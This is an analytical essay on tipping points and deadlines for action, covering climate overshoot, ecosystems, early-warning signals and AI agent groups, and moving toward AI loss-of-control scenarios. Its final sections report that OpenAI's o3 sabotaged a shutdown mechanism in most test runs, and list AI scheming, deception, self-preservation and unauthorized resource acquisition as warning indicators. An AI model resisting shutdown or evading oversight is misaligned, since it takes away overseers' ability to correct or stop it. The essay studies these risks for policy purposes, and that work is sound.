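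Climate scientists usually put the question differently. They ask how long the control parameter can stay past a threshold before it returns. For small overshoots there is a simple rule, which O'Keeffe and Wieczorek give for an equation of the same form with a curvature of 1:

longest safe time past the threshold ≈ 2 ÷ √(greatest distance past the threshold)

An overshoot that reaches 0.01 past the threshold is safe if it lasts less than about 20 time units. For an overshoot that reaches 0.04, the limit is about 10 time units, so going four times as far halves the time allowed.

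The square-root rule overestimates how long a large overshoot can safely last. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) measures an overshoot against the safety margin, which is how far from the threshold the control parameter sits before and after. In the simplest case, the parameter jumps past the threshold, stays at one level and jumps back. If it goes past the threshold by a fifth of the margin, it can safely stay there for 5.14 time units. If it goes past by five times the margin, it can stay for only 0.38. The second overshoot is 25 times as large, so the square-root rule would predict a fifth of the safe time, but the actual time is about a fourteenth. An estimate based on small overshoots could therefore overstate how long people have to reverse a large one.

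When the parameter moves back across the threshold, the old resting states reappear, but the system returns to the stable one only if it hasn't already passed the unstable one. It can therefore be too late for one system but not for another under identical conditions, because the first has moved further.

In *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) apply this reasoning to the parts of the climate that may have tipping points, such as ice sheets and coral reefs. They use published estimates of each part's warming threshold and tipping speed to count how many would tip if warming stayed at its peak and how many would tip if warming exceeded 1.5°C for only 100 years.

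| Peak warming | Parts most likely to tip if warming stays at the peak | Parts most likely to tip after 100 years above 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 4 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| 3°C | 8 to 11 | 4 |

If warming peaked below 2.5°C and exceeded 1.5°C for less than 30 years, it might be possible to avoid tipping any of them.

A low threshold doesn't imply an early deadline. The Greenland ice sheet has one of the lower warming thresholds, but it responds so slowly that in these calculations it tips only if the overshoot lasts more than 10,000 years. Coral reefs can tolerate only a small overshoot lasting a few decades. Ranking the dangers by when warming crosses each threshold could therefore give the wrong priorities for what to save first.

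Ritchie and colleagues describe several limitations of these estimates. The estimates are based on the assumption that each threshold is a fold, and they leave out most of the ways one part of the climate could help tip another. They also don't cover whether anyone could bring the temperature down in time. Lowering it steeply from a high peak would require removing carbon dioxide from the air, and technical, economic and environmental limits might make some of the overshoots impossible. The calculation shows how long an overshoot could last without tipping part of the climate, but whether people still have a chance to prevent tipping also depends on how quickly they could end the overshoot.

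### Slow remedies

In Li, Ye and colleagues' slower case, the window is 23.4 time units. If a decision takes 10 units to put into effect, the last useful decision falls 13.4 units after the threshold. If it takes 30 units, the last useful decision falls 6.6 units before the threshold. In the faster case, the window is 11.7 units, so the last useful decision falls 1.7 units after the threshold with a 10-unit delay and 18.3 units before it with a 30-unit delay.

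All four figures assume an unlimited power of reversal. Someone who can reverse only the slower drift has a window of 10.2 units, so with a lag of 10, the last useful decision comes 0.2 units after the threshold. The two moments nearly coincide only because of the numbers chosen. With a lag of 15, the last useful decision would come 4.8 units before the threshold.

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) examined this problem in a model of a fishery that can undergo a regime shift, a large, abrupt and long-lasting change in an ecosystem. In the model, either angling or building along the shore can cause the shift. Managers can cut angling quickly, but they can only gradually restore the habitat that building destroys. They can wait until a shift caused by angling is under way and still avert it, but to avert one caused by building they have to start well before it begins. Environmental Research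 Web (2009), a news site, reported that restoration would have to begin at least 45 years before the shift began.

The fishery's managers would also have to know that a shift was coming. Biggs and colleagues tested statistical early-warning signals, such as growing fluctuations, and found that the signals showed large increases only once the shift had begun. That is often too late, though it may be soon enough for managers who only need to limit angling. Managers who need to start 45 years before the shift would have to act on a forecast, while nothing in the fishery yet looked wrong.

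In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), Biggs describes "a discrete window for policy action", after which nobody can avert the shift, and advises against waiting for visible damage before acting. The study recommends research into the critical level of a warning signal, because detecting a change in the signal may not be enough. It also recommends policy processes that let society respond faster. If society can respond faster, the last useful decision can come later, even if nobody learns anything new about the fishery.

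However, reversing a change too quickly can also do harm. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek identify "points of return tipping", conditions in which a system survives a change but tips when the change is reversed too fast for it to keep up. They find such points in simplified equations but not in their model of plants and grazing animals, so it is unclear how common these points are in real ecosystems. Something similar is conceivable with AI. If a hospital's staff had stopped practising a task that an AI system does, withdrawing the system overnight might harm patients more than withdrawing it over a year. A group in that position needs a remedy fast enough to meet the deadline but slow enough to avoid a second crisis.

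### Deadlines without a bifurcation

The chance to act can also end without a bifurcation. In O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's model, grazing animals die out if the plants' growth rate rises too quickly. Suppose the growth rate rises to a peak and then returns to its old value without crossing a bifurcation. The animals' resting state never vanishes, so a manager watching only for that would get no warning. If the rise is very fast, the animals can still recover at the peak, and the return can save them. If it is somewhat slower, but still too fast for them, they are doomed before the peak, and reversing the trend at that point makes no difference.

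A climate deadline can exist without tipping. van Zalinge and colleagues calculated such deadlines with a detailed climate model called PlaSim. They first worked out how the model's temperature responds to a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, then assumed that it responds in proportion to any other change in the gas's warming effect, which rules out folds. They defined the deadline by trying later and later start years for emissions cuts until even the steepest cuts they allowed no longer left a 90% chance of warming being below 2°C in 2100.

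If people could control the concentration of carbon dioxide directly, the deadline would be around 2050. But people control emissions, and the concentration keeps rising for a while after emissions begin to fall. When van Zalinge and colleagues included this delay and let emissions fall by about 4% a year, the deadline came about 30 years earlier, between 2022 and 2029 depending on the previous path of emissions. This happens because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. By the formula they used, about 41% of any amount released is still there a century later.

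They split the time between a decision and its effect into two delays. The first is the delay before people start cutting emissions, which has technological, social, economic and institutional causes. The second is the delay between the start of those cuts and the point when the concentration starts to fall. Better institutions could shorten only the first. Hansen's ten-year warning relied on both.

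A rough comparison in the same study's simpler climate model shows that the deadline depended much more on how much risk people would accept than on whether there was a tipping point. Adding folds brought the deadline forward by 4 to 7 years, depending on the emissions path. On the middling path, with folds, the deadline was 2127 for an 80% chance of staying within the safe range and 2058 for a 99% chance. Letting the climate stay outside that range for 50 years, rather than not at all, moved the deadline from 2071 to 2116.

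None of these dates is a good guide to the real climate. PlaSim warms too much in response to carbon dioxide, so the researchers scaled its response down, and they left out uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide stays in the air.

Aengenheyster and colleagues improved on this by fitting a simpler model to results from dozens of climate models, with random variation to represent the differences between them. They distinguish the carbon budget from the deadline for starting to cut emissions. The budget is the total that people can emit from 2015 onward and still have a given chance of meeting the target. For a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, it is 424 billion tonnes of carbon. Unlike the budget, the deadline depends on how quickly emissions fall.

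The last chance to act comes before the threshold, just as a driver has to brake some distance before a wall. Suppose governments start in 2025. The table gives total emissions from 2015 onward under each of three policies.

| Policy from 2025 | Total emissions from 2015, in billions of tonnes of carbon | Emitted after the policy starts |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions stop overnight | 109 | 0 |
| Renewable share rises 5 points a year | 183 | 74 |
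| Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 335 | 226 |

The slowest policy would allow another 226 billion tonnes of emissions after it begins, more than half the budget, so it must start by 2035. Stopping all emissions overnight would still be in time until 2051. During the 16 years between those dates, the world would not yet have crossed the limit, but the slow policy could no longer keep it within the limit at the chosen odds.

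New options also move the deadline. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century moves the slow policy's deadline from 2035 to 2042. Aengenheyster and colleagues describe their dates as uncertain by a few years at most, but in their own tests, a 10% change in the constant that scales up the warming effect moves the overnight deadline for 2°C by as much as 8 years. They also assume that emissions would otherwise grow by 1% a year and leave out feedbacks that could become important at very high emissions.

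### Response lags in AI policy

Kokotajlo's first example, in which developers finish their AI systems before anyone can persuade them to stop, involves the same kind of deadline. It depends on how long the developers take to finish and how long it takes to persuade them. Some of the durations that matter for actual AI policy are already public.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large AI developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the audits start in 2028, at least 17 months after the governor signed the law. Models change faster than this schedule. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 about two months later, on November 9. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, but at that pace Anthropic would release about eight more models between the signing and the first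 audits, and about six between one annual audit and the next.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would allow more time for a response without making anyone respond faster. A two-month test could finish within the wait, but an annual audit would help only if it happened to fall then or if the auditors could come on demand.

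In the equation with the drifting parameter, slowing the drift gains the most time when the threshold is still far away. Suppose the drift has a speed of 0.001 and the threshold is 100 time units away. An unlimited reversal would work at any time in the next 123.4 units, which includes the window of 23.4 units after the threshold. If someone halves the speed today, the threshold moves to 200 units away and the window grows to 29.5, for a total of 229.5. Of the 106 extra units, 100 come before the threshold. AI progress may not follow this equation, but the same reasoning applies to steady drifts in general.

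It is tempting to compare the two months between models with the 17 months before the first audits and conclude that oversight has already failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against this. It considers the case in which

time between consequential changes to AI systems < time needed to assess them and respond

and argues that the inequality doesn't by itself show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the change. The developer may hold back a system until the response is ready. And the size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency. If six models in a row improve only at summarizing documents inside a system that has no access to anything else, a yearly check might be enough. A single update that lets a model move money without approval could cause harm before the first check.

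According to the paper, the inequality becomes worrying when developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain their effects. Release dates don't show whether this happens, because it depends on how particular companies build and release their systems. The paper similarly argues that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may leave an adequate margin even while it grows, or may already be too wide when it stops growing.

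Critics could reply that this is too relaxed, since safeguards that were adequate for one model may fail for the next, and with a long lag nobody finds out in time. A lag is a reason to keep a larger margin. But that argument, too, depends on how large the margin is now and how quickly it is shrinking, neither of which can be inferred from the lag.

In a worked example from Li and Lu's model of oversight, a government cuts yearly investment from 0.20 to 0.12. The resting state that kept oversight adequate disappears at once, but capacity starts at twice the need and takes time to fall. Restoring the old budget works as long as capacity is above 1.10 times the need. With the same constants, capacity takes about 21 years to fall to that level after the cut, or about 5.4 years if the government stops investing altogether.

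Those constants are only illustrations, and knowledge about AI probably goes out of date faster than the 10% a year they assume. If every rate in the model were ten times as high, the two windows would be about 26 months and 6.5 months. If restoring the budget then took 17 months to have any effect, about as long as the shortest possible wait for the first Illinois audits, the government could decide to reverse the partial cut up to about 9 months after making it and still save oversight. The complete cut would be too late to reverse from the first day, because the last useful decision would have been more than 10 months earlier. The two cases have the same fold and the same lag, and differ only in the speed of the decline.

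To settle whether the threshold and the last chance to act coincide in a given AI scenario, someone would need to specify the outcome, the group and its available actions, and then estimate:

- when the system would cross a threshold, if it has one
- how long each action would still work after that, given how far and how fast it can change conditions
- how long the group would take to notice the problem, agree on an action and carry it out, and how long the action would then take to work

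These estimates would be uncertain, so the answer would usually be a probability that a decision on a given date comes in time.

For AI, the lags are the easiest to estimate. Laws have starting dates, tests have known durations, and companies can rehearse withdrawing a model and time how long it takes. Nobody has comparable figures for the threshold or the window, but in a scenario without a threshold, neither is necessary. A group that expects the harm at a certain date and knows how long its remedy takes can subtract that time from the date to find its deadline, as the climate researchers in effect did, without settling whether society has a tipping point.

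## What evidence a dynamical tipping point would require

A graph that shoots upward doesn't establish a tipping point. To check a system for feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, a researcher would need to find:

- a state variable that people can measure, such as the share of an AI system's mistakes that staff catch
- a control parameter that they can measure separately, such as the share of the work the AI does
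- two lasting states under the same conditions, so that where the system settles depends on where it starts
- feedback with a loop gain of at least 1 somewhere between those states
- ideally hysteresis, which shows up only if someone reverses the control parameter and waits

### A tipping point in a test tube

Biologists have come close to meeting the whole list with yeast. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast on sucrose, which the cells break down outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar released by its neighbours. Cells therefore multiply about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones, and the slow growth of a sparse population can make it sparser still.

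Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh food. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved one cell in 750, so raising the factor works like raising the death rate. The dilution factor is the control parameter, and the density of cells is the state variable.

To find the stable states, the researchers started populations at many different densities at each of eight dilution factors and followed them for several days. At a dilution factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, populations that started below a critical density died out and the rest settled at a stable density. As the dilution factor rose, the critical density rose and the stable density fell until the two met at a fold bifurcation. At dilution factors beyond that point, every population died out.

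This map implies hysteresis. A population that had crashed to a low density at a dilution factor above 1,600 would keep shrinking if the factor were lowered to 1,000, and would recover only somewhere below 500. Dai and colleagues also tested the shrinking basin of attraction directly by adding salt for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors died out.

The researchers could do all this because they set the control parameter themselves and could start again with new yeast. Laboratory populations also avoid complications such as a fluctuating environment and links to many other species, as Kardar (2013) points out in a commentary on *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*.

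### Why recovery slows near a fold

Someone who can't map a system in this way might still look for an early-warning signal. The best-known one is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears certain bifurcations. The equation used for the rescue window shows why. With a curvature of 1, and with r for the distance to the fold, it becomes

dx/dt = r − x²

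If a disturbance moves x from the stable resting state at √r to √r + y, then

dy/dt = −2√r × y − y²

When the disturbance y is small, the y² term is negligible, so y decays at a rate of 2√r, and a fraction e^(−2√r) of it remains after one time unit. If small random pushes keep disturbing the system, that fraction is also the correlation between readings one time unit apart.

| Distance to the fold, r | Recovery speed | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between readings |
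|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.47 | 0.82 |

The fluctuations also grow, because the effects of old pushes linger while new ones arrive. If the noise has constant strength, the variance of the fluctuations is ten times as large at r = 0.01 as at r = 1. But much of the change comes late. Halfway to the fold, the correlation has risen only from 0.14 to 0.24, which is hard to detect in a short record.

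The yeast behaved much as the theory predicts. Dai and colleagues tracked at least 46 populations for five days after the populations had settled. Fluctuations in density grew more than fourfold relative to the average density, with a marked increase from a dilution factor of about 1,000. Beyond 1,200, the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, another proposed signal, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, showed no trend.

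This is good evidence that slowing happens before a fold, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could use the slowing to predict one. The researchers compared dozens of copies of the system under fixed conditions, while a forecaster usually has only one copy, under changing conditions.

A system can also tip without showing the signal. If noise causes the tipping, r needn't change. With r fixed at 1, the correlation stays at 0.14 until an unusual run of pushes carries x below the unstable resting state at −1. If r falls from 1 to below zero within a single time unit, the system passes the fold before anyone has taken more than one or two readings. A system that tips because conditions change faster than it can adjust, like O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's grazing animals, needn't come near a fold.

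Slowing also does not prove that a fold is near. In the equation dx/dt = −kx, the correlation is e^(−k). If k falls from 2 to 0.2 and stops there, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.82, as in the table, but the system has only one resting state and never tips.

### False alarms and misses

Researchers often test warning signals on historical records that end in a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how this can mislead. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent as the chance that the suspect is innocent. In a 1968 California case, an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match a description at less than 1 in 12 million, but several people in a city of millions might still match.

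Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no fold was approaching, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. Before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings) tended to rise more steadily than in the simulations as a whole. A chance collapse happens through a quick run of losses, during which successive readings are similar to each other and far from the average. So a record chosen because it ends in collapse can seem to contain a warning even though conditions were not getting worse.

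A method that directly fitted a model of the approach to a fold found no false trend in any of the 266 records, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that it may not be immune to the problem.

Studying only systems that collapsed also hides false alarms. Suppose 10 lakes out of 1,000 are about to tip, and a warning signal appears in 8 of those 10 and in 10% of the others. In a study of only the 10 lakes that tipped, the signal would have an 80% success rate. But someone watching all 1,000 would get 107 alarms, 99 of them false.

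Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* by including survivors. They analysed ten beehives in northern Italy, five that collapsed after a mite infestation and five that survived after treatment. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each indicator by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

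| Warning sign | Score with daily averages | Score with 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest indicator scored highest, at 0.66, but with only ten hives even that could be luck. The researchers chose the alarm level that worked best for average temperature. With 20-minute readings, this level triggered an alarm in all ten hives. With daily averages, it missed two of the five hives that collapsed and still triggered an alarm in all five that survived. Proverbio and colleagues think that even a poor alarm could be useful if it came a month early, and that may be right where the precaution takes little money or effort.

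The signal failed for several reasons. Temperature was a poor guide to a colony's strength. Temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated from the start, which could hide any further rise in correlation. Mites or food shortages may change the death rate too quickly, and the available records were too short. In simulations of a colony, a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled it. With much longer records, the signal took about 1,600 days to become significant, while mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

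The colony models didn't contain a fold either. Their healthy equilibrium falls smoothly to zero as the death rate rises. Recovery still slows as the equilibrium nears zero, so even a real slowdown wouldn't have shown that a colony had a second stable state to jump to.

Engineered systems may be better suited to early warning signals. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) used critical slowing down to monitor drones. Their method doesn't need an accurate model of the aircraft, which is useful because damage can make such a model invalid. "Loss of control" here means losing control of the drone's flight. Engineers can damage and fly the same design many times to learn how often the signal is wrong.

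### Groups of AI agents that tip

Experimenters can also copy a group of AI agents, set its conditions and run it again. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose one of two letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's memory held only its last few rounds.

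Once a group of 24 or 48 agents had settled on a letter, the researchers introduced committed agents that always used the other one. The whole group switched when the share of committed agents passed a critical level, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

In a group of 48, a committed minority of 2% is a single agent, and a convention that one agent can overturn is barely a lasting state. With one model, the group abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) likewise finds that both conventions are stable for some pairs of words, but only one is stable for others. So an experimenter has to check in each case that there are two lasting states.

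When either convention persists if left undisturbed but gives way to a large enough disturbance, the group's state depends on its history, which suggests hysteresis. But in their main experiments, Flint Ashery and colleagues don't withdraw the committed agents to see what happens next.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) partly addressed this with a mathematical model of large groups. It found that the critical share settles to a fixed value as a group grows, but depends heavily on which convention is being replaced and which is replacing it. In one model's population, 3% of agents could move the group from one convention to another, while moving it back took more than 63%. A third convention could raise or lower the critical share even if no agents promoted it. In 66% to 84% of the feasible switches modelled with three conventions, the committed agents could stop early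 and the group would still finish switching. A threshold measured for one challenging convention may therefore be a poor guide to how easily another could succeed.

The fullest test comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and chose its own. If m is the share holding opinion A minus the share holding B, the chance of choosing A closely followed

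P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own bias toward A. This gives a measured strength for the feedback, which the accounts of AI and society lack. The loop gain is at most β, so two lasting states require β to be above 1. They also require a small enough bias. By the study's formula, a group with β = 2 can stay on the side it is biased against only if the bias is below about 0.27. The point where that state disappears is a fold.

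De Marzo and colleagues then tested for hysteresis. They added up to 30 stubborn agents on one side, gradually replaced them with up to 30 on the other, and reversed the process. On a question about gender classification, the group switched at a different point in each direction. Across models and questions, the switching points were close to those the equation predicted.

A gap between the two journeys isn't proof by itself. As Börner and Dijkstra warn, even a linear system, which can't tip, can seem to show hysteresis if it responds slowly. Take a tank of water whose temperature follows

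dx/dt = (F − x) ÷ 2

where F is the heater setting. If F rises from 0 to 1 over 10 time units and falls back at the same speed, then x is 0.32 when F passes 0.5 on the way up and 0.67 on the way down. If someone holds the heater at 0.5, both readings drift to 0.5. Real hysteresis survives the wait.

A second experiment by De Marzo and colleagues makes lag alone an unlikely explanation. They added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 on the gender question, and the group changed sharply and stayed in its new state after those agents left. On a question about renewable energy, the group also changed sharply, but even 225 stubborn agents moved it only while they were present, so this group, unlike the first, had no second lasting state.

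Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found similar persistence among 30 agents running on small models. The belief was a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. They added agents that never gave up the belief, then removed them, and the consensus remained. But they didn't add agents that always rejected the belief, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the consensus would be to overturn.

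The evidence from a stronger model is more ambiguous. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) made a set of predictions in advance, then tested groups of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent chose one of 16 positions. One incentive pulled toward position 12 and another toward position 0. Agents also earned a little extra for sharing a position with their neighbours. Qian tested a theory that the group would respond smoothly to the two incentives, but the group jumped from one end to the other as the second incentive overtook the first.

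A jump like that doesn't require feedback, because agents that choose the larger payment will all switch when the other option starts to pay more. Better evidence comes from near the boundary, where runs with identical conditions had different outcomes. That is consistent with two lasting states, which the bonus for staying together may cause. The experiment didn't test for hysteresis, because incentives were fixed within each run.

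These results make it credible that groups of a few dozen AI agents doing simple tasks can tip. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory and didn't discuss anything. In their paper, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would otherwise favour. An organization that runs many agents could repeat such tests on its own system.

Simulations that use language models in place of people are weak evidence about human society. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention in laboratory games with people, while estimates from real social changes range from 0.3% to 40%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that Andreoni and colleagues (2021) could predict where a group of people would tip from measurable features of the group, but it cites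 assessments that language models are still inconsistent and biased stand-ins for people.

### Why a steep curve isn't enough

AI ability has jumped. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

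This is very fast progress, but no system lost a stable state. The scores come from different models, and the March models didn't change when better ones arrived. There is also no control parameter that someone could reverse to see whether the scores would fall.

Steady improvement can produce the same curve. If a series of models starts at 1% and the odds of solving a task double every month, the score is 14% after four months and 72% after eight. The odds grow at a constant rate, and the curve looks steep in the middle only because scores must lie between 0% and 100%. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much a score can depend on the test's setup. A graph that mixed the two setups could show a jump caused partly by the change of setup.

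A sudden change in one model's behaviour during training would be closer to a tipping point, because it happens within a single system. But a researcher would still need to identify what drove the change, such as the proportion of a certain kind of training data, and restore it to its old value. If the old behaviour returned promptly, the change would be steep but reversible. If it didn't, the researcher would have to keep training long enough to rule out a delayed return.

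### One society, observed once

There is only one global society, and nobody can rerun its history since 2020 with less AI. Boettiger and Hastings argue that only replication can make up for having a single example. Even a perfect record of society's collapse wouldn't show whether a threshold or bad luck had caused it.

Börner and Dijkstra propose a test for tipping in a single record. The researcher fits a linear model of how the state variable responds to its driver. The evidence points to tipping if the model works at first and then fails persistently, a refitted version works afterwards, and a known feedback accounts for the size and speed of the departure from the original model. An abrupt shift that only follows an abrupt change in the driver wouldn't pass, because a linear system can respond in the same way. In a climate model, the test distinguished runs in which the main Atlantic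 current collapsed from runs in which it weakened and recovered, but only after the researchers had chosen a suitable linear model.

The test can confirm tipping only in retrospect, because the new regime has to last at least as long as the transition did. If a society took ten years to change, nobody could confirm that it had tipped until ten years after the change ended. Börner and Dijkstra also leave open how their definition applies to systems that adapt, as societies do.

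A more usable test would start with smaller units. Take 40 hospitals where AI reads some of the scans before radiologists do. The state variable could be the share of deliberately planted errors that the radiologists catch, and the control parameter the share of scans that the AI reads first. A second team would check every scan, so that no patient depended on the experiment. Before starting, the researchers would publish where they expected a threshold and which results would count against one. They would then:

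- compare hospitals that use AI equally but start with different levels of skill, to see whether they converge on one level or split between two
- measure whether a one-point loss of skill leads staff to hand over enough extra work to cost them another point
- raise the AI's share of scans in some hospitals, lower it again, and wait longer than retraining normally takes
- record every warning, including those in hospitals that never lose their skills

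If skill always returned to its old level when the AI's share returned to its old level, the hospitals would have no tipping point over the range tested. The case for a tipping point would be strong if hospitals split into two lasting groups and those that lost their skills didn't regain them when the AI's share fell. But this evidence would apply only to radiology. Extending the case to society would also require measuring how much a loss of skill in one institution causes further losses in others.

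## What evidence a strategic point of no return would require

Suppose the hospital study finds a tipping point: radiologists who hand most of their scans to AI lose their skill and don't regain it when the AI's share of the work falls. A health minister who read the results still wouldn't know whether it was too late to bring that skill back, because a chart of skill against AI use, however many years it covers, doesn't show what else the minister could do. The minister might be able to pay retired radiologists to teach, recruit from countries that use less AI, or make every trainee read scans unaided for two years.

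A time series of a system's past behavior cannot alone establish a strategic point of no return, because that depends on what people could still do, including things they have never tried. The claim "it is too late" leaves four things unspecified. Two of them, which outcome matters and what chance of success counts as enough, are choices. The other two, who is acting and what they can do, are questions of fact that require evidence about who could act, what powers and tools they hold, how fast they can detect a problem and respond, and how others would react.

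### Actors, tools, speed and reactions

The people who could act against a dangerous AI model include its developer, the companies whose data centres run it, the businesses that use it, and several governments. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents with natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. So even if the US government has run out of options, the Chinese government's options still need to be considered. Some international bodies can also act without waiting for governments to agree. The policy institute Chatham House gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, which could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI.

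A regulator may have the authority to order a shutdown but be unable to enforce it because it has no list of the machines to shut down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* models control as a loop in which sensors report what is happening, a controller chooses an action, and actuators carry it out. A researcher would need evidence about every part of the loop for each actor, because one missing part can make an option useless.

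Speed includes the time it takes to notice a problem. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited outside checking. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

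Other people's reactions can remove an option. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and at first the officials had leverage over its developer. Then a rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download. The officials lost their leverage, which made the rival's release a point of no return for that option, but they could still protect vulnerable infrastructure and warn the organizations most at risk.

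### Ruling out every option

The claim that one group can no longer make a difference requires evidence about that group. The much stronger claim that nobody can make a difference requires ruling out every serious option, since a single workable one would refute it.

Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three extreme responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: using another AI to destroy it, shutting down the internet, and detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He found that each has serious limitations and risks. But he considered only technical measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. His findings therefore suggest that the United States has no good technical way to stop such an AI worldwide on its own. They don't rule out local measures, such as power companies disconnecting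 their own control systems, or agreements between governments.

To support a universal claim, someone also has to estimate the best combination of options' chance of success, not just rule out options one at a time. Suppose ten options each have a 5% chance of preventing a disaster, and 5% is too little to count as significant. If they succeed or fail independently, a group that tries all ten has about a 40% chance. But if all ten depend on the same communications network, and that network is the part most likely to fail, trying all ten may be little better than trying one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on.

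People can also easily mistake a lack of planning for a lack of options. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the STAMP paper, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That definition covers cases where no path exists as well as cases where nobody has looked for one yet.

### What warning levels measure

The most detailed public scheme for watching the risk is the one that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published for the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026. It adapts a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are:

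- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without authorization
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift in behaviour

Researchers have already documented all seven behaviours. The warning level, from 0 to 5, depends on how often the behaviours appear, where, and in what combinations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what today's level is.

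All seven indicators describe what AI systems do. None measures people's ability to respond, for example how quickly a company can withdraw a model or how many hospitals can work without one, so the scheme could miss a gradual loss of that ability.

The scheme's chart also marks a threshold above which AI systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". People could still destroy a data centre after that point, so crossing the threshold would make regaining control "extremely costly", in Gruetzemacher's terms, rather than "impossible".

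Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that AI may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI acts faster than people can respond. Given the last two limits, a companion list of indicators could track how many organizations would have to act to withdraw a model and how long each would need.

One cited experiment does test a tool, the off switch. Palisade Research gave AI models a task and tried to shut down their environment partway through. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. This is good evidence against relying on an off switch that a model can tamper with. It provides little evidence about a switch that the model can't reach, such as one on the building's power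 supply.

### What exercises can show

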